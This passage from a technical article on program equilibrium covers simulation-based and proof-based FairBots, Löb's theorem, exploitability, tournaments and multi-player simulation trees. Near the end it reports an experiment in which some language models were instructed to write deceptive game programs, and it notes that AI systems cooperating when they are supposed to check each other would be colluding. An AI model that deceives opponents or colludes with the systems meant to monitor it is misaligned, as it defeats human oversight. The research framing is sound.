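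With this translation, the payoffs match in every game, separable or not. In the program game, player 1's bot plays its opening action with probability ε and otherwise responds to one draw, while player 2's real program makes a separate draw. The same happens in the last round of the repeated game, where player 1 is still playing its opening action with probability ε and otherwise responds to player 2's draw from the round before, which is separate from player 2's current draw.

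A player who deviates from a pair of π-bots therefore gets only what some unchanging strategy would get per round in the repeated game. If two myopic strategies are in equilibrium in that game, and each player does the same thing in every round unless someone deviates, then neither player can gain by switching to an unchanging strategy. It follows that neither can gain by switching to a different program, so the matching π-bots are a program equilibrium. With separable payoffs, this holds even if the players' behaviour varies from round to round. The result explains why tit for tat and the FairBot had the same upper bound of 2/3 on ε.

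### Giving one coin more

On AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested two ways for a bot to respond to an opponent that doesn't play its part in a good equilibrium. It could punish the opponent, or it could choose an action that gives itself an acceptable payoff whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld added that the bot could be slightly more cooperative than the opponent, which might gradually move both players towards a better outcome.

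This is easiest to see in a game with degrees of cooperation. Suppose each player has 10 coins and decides how many to give away. A coin is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 3 to the other player if given away. Player 2 submits a grudging program with ε = 0.1, which opens by giving nothing and otherwise gives as many coins as player 1's program gave in the simulation. Player 1 also uses ε = 0.1 and opens by giving all 10. It can either match what player 2 gave or give one coin more, up to 10. The average results are:

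| Player 1's policy | Coins player 1 gives | Coins player 2 gives | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 5.26 | 4.74 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| One coin more | 7.45 | 6.71 | 22.7 | 25.7 |

If both programs match, a chain that starts from player 2's opening stays at 0 however long it is. With the second policy, player 1's program adds a coin each time it responds, so a long chain climbs towards 10. Player 1 earns less than player 2 in both rows, but it earns more by adding a coin than by matching. At ε = 0.01 the chains are longer, and both programs give more than 9 coins on average.

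The extra coin also gives player 2 a reason to keep one coin. If player 2 submits a program that always gives 9, player 1's program always gives 10, and player 2 gets 31 instead of the 30 it would get by giving all 10. Two bots with this policy are therefore not in equilibrium, although they give everything to each other.

Player 1's bot can fix this by adding a coin when it receives 8 or fewer and matching 9 or 10. Player 2's best alternative to giving 10 is then to give 8, which earns it 29.3. Two such bots therefore form an equilibrium in which each player gets 30. They can still get a grudging opponent to give 9 coins.

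Filan wondered whether the opening action already made the bot slightly more cooperative than its opponent. Oesterheld replied that it does so only some of the time, at random, whereas a policy can add a little cooperation at every response. He guessed that punishing policies are enough to characterise the possible equilibria, and that more generous ones would be useful for robustness. He suggested that if an opponent cooperates on terms biased in its own favour, a bot might stay somewhat cooperative but punish enough to make the bias unprofitable.

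### Exploitability

On AXRP, Oesterheld defined a strategy's *exploitability* as how much more the other player can get than the player using the strategy. He said that a π-bot is as exploitable as the repeated-game strategy behind it. The two amounts are equal if the repeated game's total payoffs are multiplied by ε to give per-round payoffs.

Tit for tat cooperates in round 1 against a player who always defects. With the standard payoffs, it gets 0 in that round and the defector gets 4. Both then get 1 in each later round, and with ε = 0.1 there are 9 later rounds on average. In the program game with the same ε, the FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability 0.1 and defects otherwise.

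| | Defector | Tit for tat or FairBot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, expected total | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Repeated game, per round | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Program game | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

No opponent can get further ahead than one that always defects. In the repeated game, the opponent gains a lead of 4 by defecting while tit for tat cooperates, and loses it when tit for tat defects while the opponent cooperates. Tit for tat defects in the round after each defection, so it is never more than one defection behind. In the program game, an opponent that defects with probability q faces a FairBot that defects with probability (1 − ε)q, so its expected lead is 4q − 4(1 − ε)q = 4εq. This is largest at q = 1, where it equals 4ε.

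A more generous policy is easier to exploit. In the coin game at ε = 0.1, a program that gives nothing outscores the matching bot by 4 and the bot that adds a coin by 7.6.

A program with low exploitability can still do poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, no opponent can get more than DefectBot does, so DefectBot has an exploitability of zero. But two DefectBots get only 1 each, while two FairBots get 3 each.

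### Only one past action

Not every repeated-game strategy is myopic. Filan brought up a strategy he called "win-stay, lose-switch", better known as *win-stay, lose-shift*. A player who uses it repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated, and changes to the other action if the opponent defected:

| Own last action | Opponent's last action | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | C |
| C | D | D |
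| D | C | D |
| D | D | C |

After the opponent cooperates, the next action can be C or D, depending on the player's own last action. A π-bot receives only the opponent's action, so it can't choose between them. The player's own last action doesn't occur in the bot's chain of simulations either. In the four-round example, player 1's real program responds to player 2's move in round 3, but player 1's own move in round 3 belongs to the other chain. Oesterheld agreed that the format is "really very restrictive".

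Grim trigger is impossible for a similar reason. After the opponent cooperates, a grim-trigger player cooperates only if the opponent has never defected. A bot that receives a single C can't determine whether the opponent defected earlier. If it cooperates after C and defects after D, it is playing tit for tat.

The loss of memory makes occasional defections much harder to deter. Suppose ε = 0.1 and an opponent in the repeated game defects with probability 5% in each round. Tit for tat then defects in the last round with probability 4.5%. Grim trigger does so with probability 31%, because it responds to a defection in any earlier round.

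π-bots therefore cannot reproduce some equilibria of the repeated game. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation in the repeated game if ε is at most 1/3, but no pair of π-bots can sustain cooperation with certainty in the corresponding program game. To cooperate with certainty, they must open with C and respond to C with C. Their harshest possible response to D is to always defect, which makes them FairBots, but an opponent gains by occasionally defecting against a FairBot in this game.

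The restriction also matters when a player is supposed to randomise. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to 6, and player 2 then either returns 2 and keeps 4 or returns 4 and keeps 2. If player 2 returned 4 slightly more than half the time, player 1 would get a little over 3 on average by sending, and player 2 would get almost 3 instead of 0.

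π-bots can't sustain this arrangement. If player 1's bot always sends, it must send after simulating a return of 2 as well as after a return of 4, because both happen when player 2 follows the plan. But then it sends whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does better by always returning 2. A single action doesn't reveal whether player 2 is mixing in the agreed proportions. More simulations could help, but if each run starts two others, the chain may never end. Cooper and colleagues had to change how the bots stop before they could give them a full memory, and with that memory the bots can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends and player 2 returns each amount about half the time.

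## How the bots fare against other programs

Oesterheld meant the ε-grounded FairBot to be more robust than CliqueBot, meaning it should cooperate with programs somewhat unlike itself. Because this aim is informal, no theorem proves that a program is robust, and one has to check possible opponents one by one. The table gives the results for a FairBot with ε = 0.1 and the standard payoffs.

| Opponent | FairBot cooperates | Opponent cooperates | FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
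|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten copy of the FairBot | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| FairBot with ε = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Program that defects 5% of the time | 95.5% | 95% | 2.895 | 2.915 |
| Copying bot that opens with D, ε = 0.1 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| DefectBot | 10% | 0% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| CliqueBot | 10% | 0% | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Extra spaces, renamed variables and reordered lines in the opponent's program make no difference, because the FairBot never reads its text. The outcome is also the same if the opponent is a FairBot with a different ε. For example, if the two values of ε are 0.1 and 0.01, the programs' probabilities of cooperating, x and y, satisfy x = 0.1 + 0.9y and y = 0.01 + 0.99x, and the only solution is x = y = 1. The two programs would cooperate even if the opponent's ε were 0.9, but they would not be in equilibrium, because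 a player who submitted DefectBot against the FairBot with ε = 0.9 would get 3.7, which is more than mutual cooperation gives.

The FairBot and the copying bot that opens with D cooperate only about half the time, depending on which program stops the chain, even though both reciprocate and their code differs by only one letter. The players therefore have to agree on what to do first, though they don't have to use identical programs.

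The FairBot loses little against the program that defects 5% of the time, and punishes it only slightly. CliqueBot would always defect against that program, leaving it with a payoff of 0.05. Which response is better depends on why the program defects, which the payoff table doesn't show.

### A program that looks for a proof

The other well-known replacement for CliqueBot doesn't run its opponent at all:

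```
if there is a proof that the opponent's program
   cooperates with this program: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

This is the *proof-based FairBot*. According to Oesterheld, it goes back to unpublished work by Slepnev and first appeared in print in 2014. Later papers call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which logicians can encode statements about programs and proofs as statements about numbers.

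The proof-based program cooperates with CooperateBot, because it can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates, and defects against DefectBot. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only if the opponent does. The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have this guarantee.

Two copies cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, but this circularity does not cause an infinite regress, as it does when two programs run each other.

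Peano arithmetic can't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, even though this seems obvious. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can also prove P.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, constructed so that it is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume that arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". Then:

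1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. If S is provable, arithmetic can also prove *that* S is provable, by checking the proof. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. By assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what S states, so these steps have proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and by step 3, P is true.

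All of this reasoning can take place inside arithmetic, so arithmetic proves P.

Let P be the statement that a proof-based FairBot cooperates with its copy. If P is provable, the FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. This follows directly from the code, so "if P is provable, then P" is provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, P is also provable, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

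No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so the program above isn't strictly a program. In 2019, Andrew Critch solved this problem with a version that searches only proofs up to a given length, say a million characters. Oesterheld told AXRP that two such programs still cooperate if they search far enough, and that their limits needn't be equal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this kind of bounded search in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

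Löb's argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld pointed out that the proof would still work if the labels of the two actions were swapped. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would therefore defect against its copy. What the program tries to prove determines whether it cooperates with its copy, just as the opening action does for an ε-grounded bot.

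A simpler variant, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), avoids Löb's theorem. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent cooperates too. Against an exact copy, both halves of this implication are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. The proof is still easy if the copy has different spacing.

### When one player simulates and the other proves

Players who write their programs independently may not choose the same approach. If one submits the ε-grounded FairBot and the other a proof-based FairBot, the simulation could conceivably get stuck in the proof search, or the proof search could fail on a program that acts at random. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that the two programs cooperate:

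1. If it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-based bot cooperates. This follows from the proof-based bot's code.
2. If the proof-based bot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot. It either cooperates outright or copies a C.
3. Together, these give: if it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. So the proof-based bot cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does too.

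CIMCIC needs even fewer steps, because step 2 is already the implication it tries to prove. Oesterheld writes that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot "is like playing against a copy". The randomness is easy to handle because the proof only has to cover two cases, the random inputs that make FairBot cooperate outright and those that make it simulate. The proof-based bot never runs any program, so there is no long chain of simulations.

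With the standard payoffs, each of these mixed pairs is an equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, because both players get 3 and no program can get more than 3 against any of the bots. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of the bots.

The upper bound on ε is needed only because the ε-grounded FairBot punishes defection mildly. The harsher proof-based bot always defects against a program that defects 5% of the time, because no proof of cooperation exists, and the program gets 0.05 on average. In the earlier example with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, two proof-based FairBots are therefore still in equilibrium, although two ε-grounded ones are not. A mixed pair isn't in equilibrium there either, since the player who faces the ε-grounded FairBot gains by occasionally defecting.

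### What each approach demands

A proof covers everything an opponent could do in the game, while a simulation yields one action that a random program might not repeat. But proofs are often infeasible. Oesterheld asked on AXRP which programs one can prove things about in practice, and Daniel Filan mentioned that it may be too hard for neural networks. Running a neural network is easier, and doesn't require access to its internals if the owner lets others submit inputs and see the outputs.

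Filan read the work on proofs less literally, as a model of parties who have good grounds for their beliefs about each other. Something like Löb's theorem would have to hold for such beliefs, and he wasn't sure that it does. He also noted that a player who expects proof-based opponents should keep its program simple so that they can prove things about it. A player who expects to be simulated needs a program that finishes quickly, but it doesn't have to be easy to prove things about.

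The main drawback of simulating is the time it takes, since two FairBots need about 1/ε nested runs. Oesterheld proposes a shortcut, which is to draw the depth of the chain directly, and this also works for other ε-grounded π-bots. A compiler would first have to recognise the opponent as such a bot, which it could hardly do if the opponent were a neural network. It would then draw a depth, take an opening action from the program that stops there, and apply the two policies in turn until it reached the top of the chain.

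Long chains of simulations also cause trouble when the opponent limits how long a simulation can run. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent and copies the result but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. Suppose a second is enough for 20 nested runs. Against a FairBot with ε = 0.1, only the FairBot's ten runs can stop the chain, and the probability that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35%. BudgetBot then defects, although both programs were written to reciprocate. With ε = 0.3, this happens in only about 3% of games. A commenter on the post suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to its simulations.

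### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Against CooperateBot, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 3, while DefectBot would get 4. Filan found this "pretty sad". Most things in the world behave the same way regardless of anyone's policy, and there is no point in being generous to something that cooperates unconditionally. People also submit naive programs to real tournaments, and a good entry would exploit them.

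Oesterheld's reply was that a CooperateBot submitted by a strategic player may not be what it seems. The player might have chosen its program at random from a hierarchy:

- Level 0 is CooperateBot.
- Level 1 cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with level 0.
- Level 2 cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with level 1, and so on.

Suppose player 2 picks level 0, which is CooperateBot, with probability 10%, and each further level is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. Level 1 then has probability 9%. If player 1's program defects against CooperateBot, player 1's payoff rises by 1 in 10% of games. But level 1 checks for this and defects in response, which lowers player 1's payoff by 3 in 9% of games. On average, player 1 gains 0.1 and loses 0.27 per game.

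The same comparison applies at every level. If player 2 picks level 0 with probability ε and each further level is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, defecting at any level brings no net gain when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1. This is the same as the FairBot's condition, ε ≤ 2/3. Here player 2 randomises once, before submitting a program, whereas the FairBot randomises while it runs.

The higher levels are needed because a single test is easy to cheat. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program equivalent to level 1 and an opponent that cooperates with programs that ignore their input but defects against all others. This opponent passes the level 1 program's test and exploits that program. Level 2 of the hierarchy would catch this.

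The strength of this reply depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld would be suspicious of a CooperateBot from someone who has published on program equilibrium. In an open tournament he would mostly try to exploit one, and he guessed that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful.

Ideally, a program would determine whether its own defection would make the opponent defect, and exploit the opponent only if it wouldn't. In a repeated game, it can test this, for example by defecting in round 20 and observing the response. In a program game, the program produces only one action, and its code already determines that action or its probability. Whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected is then a question about something that may be impossible, and it isn't clear what it means. One could simulate the opponent against DefectBot, but DefectBot is a different program, and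 the opponent can distinguish the two.

Oesterheld thought the question might be easier to define if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. A player could then replace every call that the opponent makes to the player's program with a fixed action. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a bot that does a version of this by editing the opponent's code. The bot replaces the opponent's simulations of it with C and checks whether the edited program can still defect. It correctly clears the ε-grounded FairBot, but it fails to recognise its own copy, which inspects and edits code instead of simulating, so two copies defect against each other.

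### PrudentBot

*PrudentBot* is a proof-based program that exploits CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, and PrudentBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot.

The second test requires stronger axioms. To prove that a proof-based FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that the FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Filan saw a coordination problem here, since it is hard for other programs to prove things about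 a program that relies on too strong a system.

An ε-grounded FairBot would fail the test as stated, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the FairBot then cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε. With θ = 0.95, a FairBot with ε = 0.05 passes and one with ε = 0.1 does not. In the second case PrudentBot defects, and the payoffs are the same as when the FairBot plays DefectBot.

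PrudentBot also does badly against the hierarchy. It defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against it. PrudentBot then finds no proof that level 1 cooperates, so it defects too, which makes level 2 defect, and the same happens at each higher level. With the probabilities above, PrudentBot gets a payoff of 4 in 10% of games and 1 in the rest, or 1.3 on average, while a FairBot gets 3.

Oesterheld doubts the test because an opponent's behaviour towards DefectBot may not show how it would respond to PrudentBot's defection. One could instead add a line to the ε-grounded FairBot to make it defect against any program that never uses its input. Oesterheld thought tricks like this would help in a tournament but found them unsatisfying.

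### What tournaments have found

The top three programs in the 2013 tournament acted at random, and each match was played only once. A reader later reran the tournament 100 times, and the original winner fell to third place with an average of 35.0 points. The new winner averaged 37.1. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everything else, so it passed the test that level 1 applies, which the organiser had used as the sample entry in the rules. Before defecting, it waited for 9 of the 10 seconds allowed, so that opponents that ran it more than once would exceed the limit and lose points.

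Selbram's entry K came second with 36.2. It was a copying program in the tradition of FairBot, with an extra check meant to make it defect against programs that don't seriously simulate their opponents. In the published run it never cooperated with anyone, so its score is little evidence of how well copying works. Selbram had expected many more copying programs and much more mutual cooperation.

In a 2014 tournament, programs played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. According to the announcement, programs could run each other but not read each other's source code, and the penalty for running out of time was smaller than in 2013. Eleven programs entered, and weaker ones dropped out after each stage. The successful entries simulated later rounds to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and defected only if it wouldn't. One of the joint winners exploited opponents that didn't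 run simulations and played tit for tat against those that did. The repeated rounds and the ban on reading code both made it easier to find out what would happen after a defection.

Filan took part in a more recent contest on the forecasting site Manifold, which required very short JavaScript programs and disqualified slow ones. Many entrants' programs searched the opponent's code for a string that signalled cooperation. He told AXRP that such crude checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit anything cleverer into the length limit.

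### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write such programs and read those of others. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read programs by asking them whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a Python library, would cooperate with CooperateBot for ten rounds in a row. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced all names with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes with strategies that randomise, which is a drawback for ε-grounded bots. The test also measures only whether a model can predict behaviour towards CooperateBot, which an opponent can fake.

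In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, both models saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment with a game about collecting coins on a grid.

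All three types generally did best against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only moderately. The deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and ended up as variants of tit for tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful types spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. They describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions, and a program equilibrium has to withstand every alternative program. The programs could also reciprocate by responding to earlier rounds, without simulating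 their opponents. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models would come up with an ε-grounded bot for a game played once.

Other work relaxes the assumption that programs must be code, or that each player sees the other's whole program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other player's program, and *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* has participants submit a few paragraphs of plain English that everyone can read. Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a probability distribution over what the opponent's program might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more precise information increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread. They don't consider more cooperation good in every setting, because AI systems that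 cooperate when they are supposed to check each other are colluding.

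## Why simulating several opponents may never end

With two players, an ε-grounded bot runs at most one simulation, and so does every run beneath it. The runs form a chain, which ends as soon as one of them stops. With three players, a bot may have to respond to a defection by either opponent, so the obvious extension is to simulate both:

```
with probability ε: play the opening action
otherwise: run both opponents' programs,
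           and respond to the two actions they output
```

Every run may now start two more, so the runs form a tree, which Cooper and colleagues describe as "a hydra of simulations". The real program cannot return an answer until every branch has ended.

### The chance that the tree ends

Suppose all three players submit this program with the same ε. Let f(t) be the probability that at most t levels of simulation lie beneath a given run. A run has nothing beneath it only if it stops at once, so f(0) = ε. To have at most t levels beneath it, a run must either stop at once or start two simulations that each have at most t − 1 levels beneath them. The two simulations use separate random numbers, so their probabilities multiply:

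f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

At ε = 0.1, this gives f(0) = 0.1, f(1) = 0.109, f(2) ≈ 0.1107 and f(3) ≈ 0.1110. The values keep rising, but by less and less, and they approach a number x that the equation leaves unchanged:

x = ε + (1 − ε)x², or equivalently (x − 1)((1 − ε)x − ε) = 0.

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, the second solution is the smaller one, and f(t) can never get past it. It starts below, at ε, and whenever f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), the next value is at most

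ε + (1 − ε) × ε²/(1 − ε)² = ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

So the probability that a program ever halts is ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 1/9, or about 11%, and most of that comes from the 10% of runs that stop without simulating anything. All three programs halt in only one game in 729. A smaller ε, which only lengthened the chain of simulations with two players, makes halting less likely here. At ε = 0.01, each program halts about 1% of the time.

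If ε is 1/2 or more, the tree ends with probability 1. At exactly 1/2, however, each level contains one simulation on average, so the expected total is infinite. Above 1/2, the expected total is finite (4 simulations at ε = 0.6, for example), but the bots act without simulating in most games, so they have little power to punish.

### More than one simulation per run

The same argument works for any rule about how many simulations to start. Let a_k be the probability that a run directly starts exactly k simulations, and define

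g(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …

Then f(t) = g(f(t − 1)). The curve g passes through 1 at x = 1, and its slope there is a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + …, which is the expected number of simulations per run. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve lies below the line y = x just to the left of 1. The values f(t) then get stuck somewhere below 1. So if each run starts more than one simulation on average, there is a positive chance that the programs never halt. (The same mathematics gives the chance that a family name dies out, when each bearer passes it on to a random number of children.)

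With n players, a bot that simulates everyone else starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) simulations on average. With four players, this average is above 1 when ε is below 2/3, and with eleven players, when ε is below 0.9.

The rule also applies to two-player games. A bot that simulates its single opponent twice, to better estimate how the opponent randomises, follows the same equation as the three-player bot and halts just as rarely.

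### Simulating one opponent at random

The simplest way to keep the expected number of simulations per run below one is to pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. Each run then starts 1 − ε simulations on average, whatever the number of players, and the tree becomes a chain again. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own, while each defector adds 2 to its own payoff only. All three players get 3 each if they all cooperate and 2 each if they all defect. A lone defector gets 4, while the other two get 2 each.

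Each bot cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two at random and copies its action. If all three players submit this bot, they always cooperate. Suppose player 1 instead submits a program that defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that player 2's bot defects. By symmetry, player 3's bot also defects with probability p. Player 2's bot simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3 with the same probability, so

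p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p,

which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Half of the simulations go to the wrong player, but they still have an effect, because player 3's bot passes on the defections it copied from player 1. At ε = 0.1, each of the two bots defects about 82% as often as player 1 does.

Defecting gains player 1 a net 1, and each defection by another player costs it 1. Its expected gain from deviating is therefore

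q − 2p = q × [1 − 2(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)].

This is zero or negative when 2(1 − ε) ≥ 1 + ε, or equivalently ε ≤ 1/3. The three bots are then in equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, a player who submits DefectBot gets about 2.36 instead of 3.

The bots can also simulate in a circle, with player 1 simulating player 2, player 2 simulating player 3 and player 3 simulating player 1. If player 1 deviates, player 3's bot defects with probability (1 − ε)q and player 2's with probability (1 − ε)²q. Player 1 gains nothing by deviating as long as (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² ≥ 1, which allows ε up to about 0.38. Punishment is slightly harsher in the circle than with random choice, but the players have to agree on the circle's direction. If players 2 and 3 simulated only each other, player 1 could defect unnoticed.

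Simulating both opponents with a large ε would not work in this game. If ε is above 1/2, the simulation tree ends in finite time on average, but the other two bots then defect against DefectBot with probability at most 1 − ε each. Together they take less than 1 from DefectBot on average, so it gains more than it loses.

### When the punisher has to know who started it

Copying a random opponent works here because a defection hurts everyone. A bot that receives a D can defect in return without knowing which player defected first. Cooper and colleagues construct another three-player game in which that information is essential:

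- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which adds 3 to everyone's payoff, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing.
- Player 1 can do nothing (C), take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3 (P₂), or take 3 from player 3 and give it to player 2 (P₃). None of this affects player 1's own payoff.

These are some of the outcomes:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
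|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | 6, 6, 6 |
| C | D | C | 3, 11, 3 |
| P₂ | D | C | 3, 8, 6 |
| C | D | D | 0, 8, 8 |
| P₂ | D | D | 0, 5, 11 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting alone. Player 1 can take back 3 of this by playing P₂, and player 3 can take back another 3 by defecting, so only both punishments together outweigh the gain. Mutual cooperation gives players 2 and 3 each more than their minimax value of 5, and Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain it.

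Suppose player 1's bot simulates player 2's program and receives a D. Player 2's program may have defected unprovoked, or it may have simulated player 3's program, received a D, and correctly defected as a punishment. Player 1's bot receives a D in both cases, but P₂ is the right response only in the first.

It's easiest to see how badly this turns out when ε is so small that one can ignore it. If either player 2 or player 3 submits DefectBot, the other one's bot simulates it and defects too. Player 1's bot then receives a D whichever of them it simulates:

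| Player 1's rule | Player 2's payoff from submitting DefectBot | Player 3's payoff from submitting DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate player 2, and punish player 2 after a D | 5 | 11 |
| Simulate player 3, and punish player 3 after a D | 11 | 5 |
| Simulate either at random, and punish that one after a D | 8 | 8 |

The first rule deters player 2 from defecting but rewards player 3 for it, because player 1 responds by taking 3 from player 2 and giving it to player 3. No other rule deters both. When both defect, players 2 and 3 have 16 between them, and player 1 can only move money from one to the other. Player 1 responds the same way whoever defected first, so the two numbers in each row must add up to 16. At least one of them is therefore 8 or more, which exceeds the 6 that a player gets by cooperating.

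Cooper and colleagues prove the general case, in which player 1 may simulate players 2 and 3 with any probabilities that add up to less than 1. If player 1 punishes the player it caught defecting, deterring player 2 requires the probability of simulating player 2 to exceed that of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires the same margin in the other direction, so player 1 can't deter both. Punishing the player it didn't simulate leads to a similar contradiction.

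Player 3's bot could make its own defections unambiguous by never simulating player 2. But then it wouldn't punish player 2, and player 1's punishment alone is too weak. The game has a solution with simulating programs, but they need a record of earlier time steps that shows who defected first.

### Letting only one player simulate

No regress arises if only one of the players can simulate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies two-player games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do and then plays a best response. In the main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines to use the system.

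Suppose Alice can simulate the system for $7,000. Bobble can't rely on her to do so, because if the system always cooperated, she would save the money and trust it blindly. In the cooperative equilibrium, the system defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If simulation were cheaper, the system would defect less often, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Simulation doesn't help both players in every game, and it can hurt both if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

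In that model, a simulation reveals exactly what the system will do, even if the system randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the simulator learns only the probabilities. In a similar trust game, this makes simulation useless. Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so once she has paid to simulate, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than five times out of six. Bob therefore has no reason to submit one that cooperates much more often than that. But a robot that cooperates only slightly more often than that earns Alice too little to cover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and she walks away as she does in the original game.

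Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, which reduces both her possible gain and her possible loss. Bob then has to keep the robot's cooperation rate at about 88% or higher, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust. There is probably no simple general test for such cases. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large games.

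An ε-grounded bot gets less information from a simulation than either kind of simulator. But the simulators in these papers face an opponent that can't simulate them in return. One-sided simulation wouldn't solve the transfer game, where player 2 and player 3 each have to detect and punish the other's defections.

### Stopping every simulation at the same depth

The three-player tree fails to end because each branch must stop independently, and new branches appear faster than old ones stop. If all runs at the same depth stopped together, the tree would be finite no matter when the stopping signal came. It could still be large, since the average depth for ε = 0.1 is 9, and a tree in which each run simulates two others has 512 runs at that depth.

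DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use an outside device to give all runs on the same level of nesting the same signal to stop. The device tracks how deeply nested each run is and draws one random number between 0 and 1 for every level. Each run can read the numbers for its own level and the next one down. The device does not reveal which level a run is on, because a program that could detect the top level would defect there and cooperate in every simulation.

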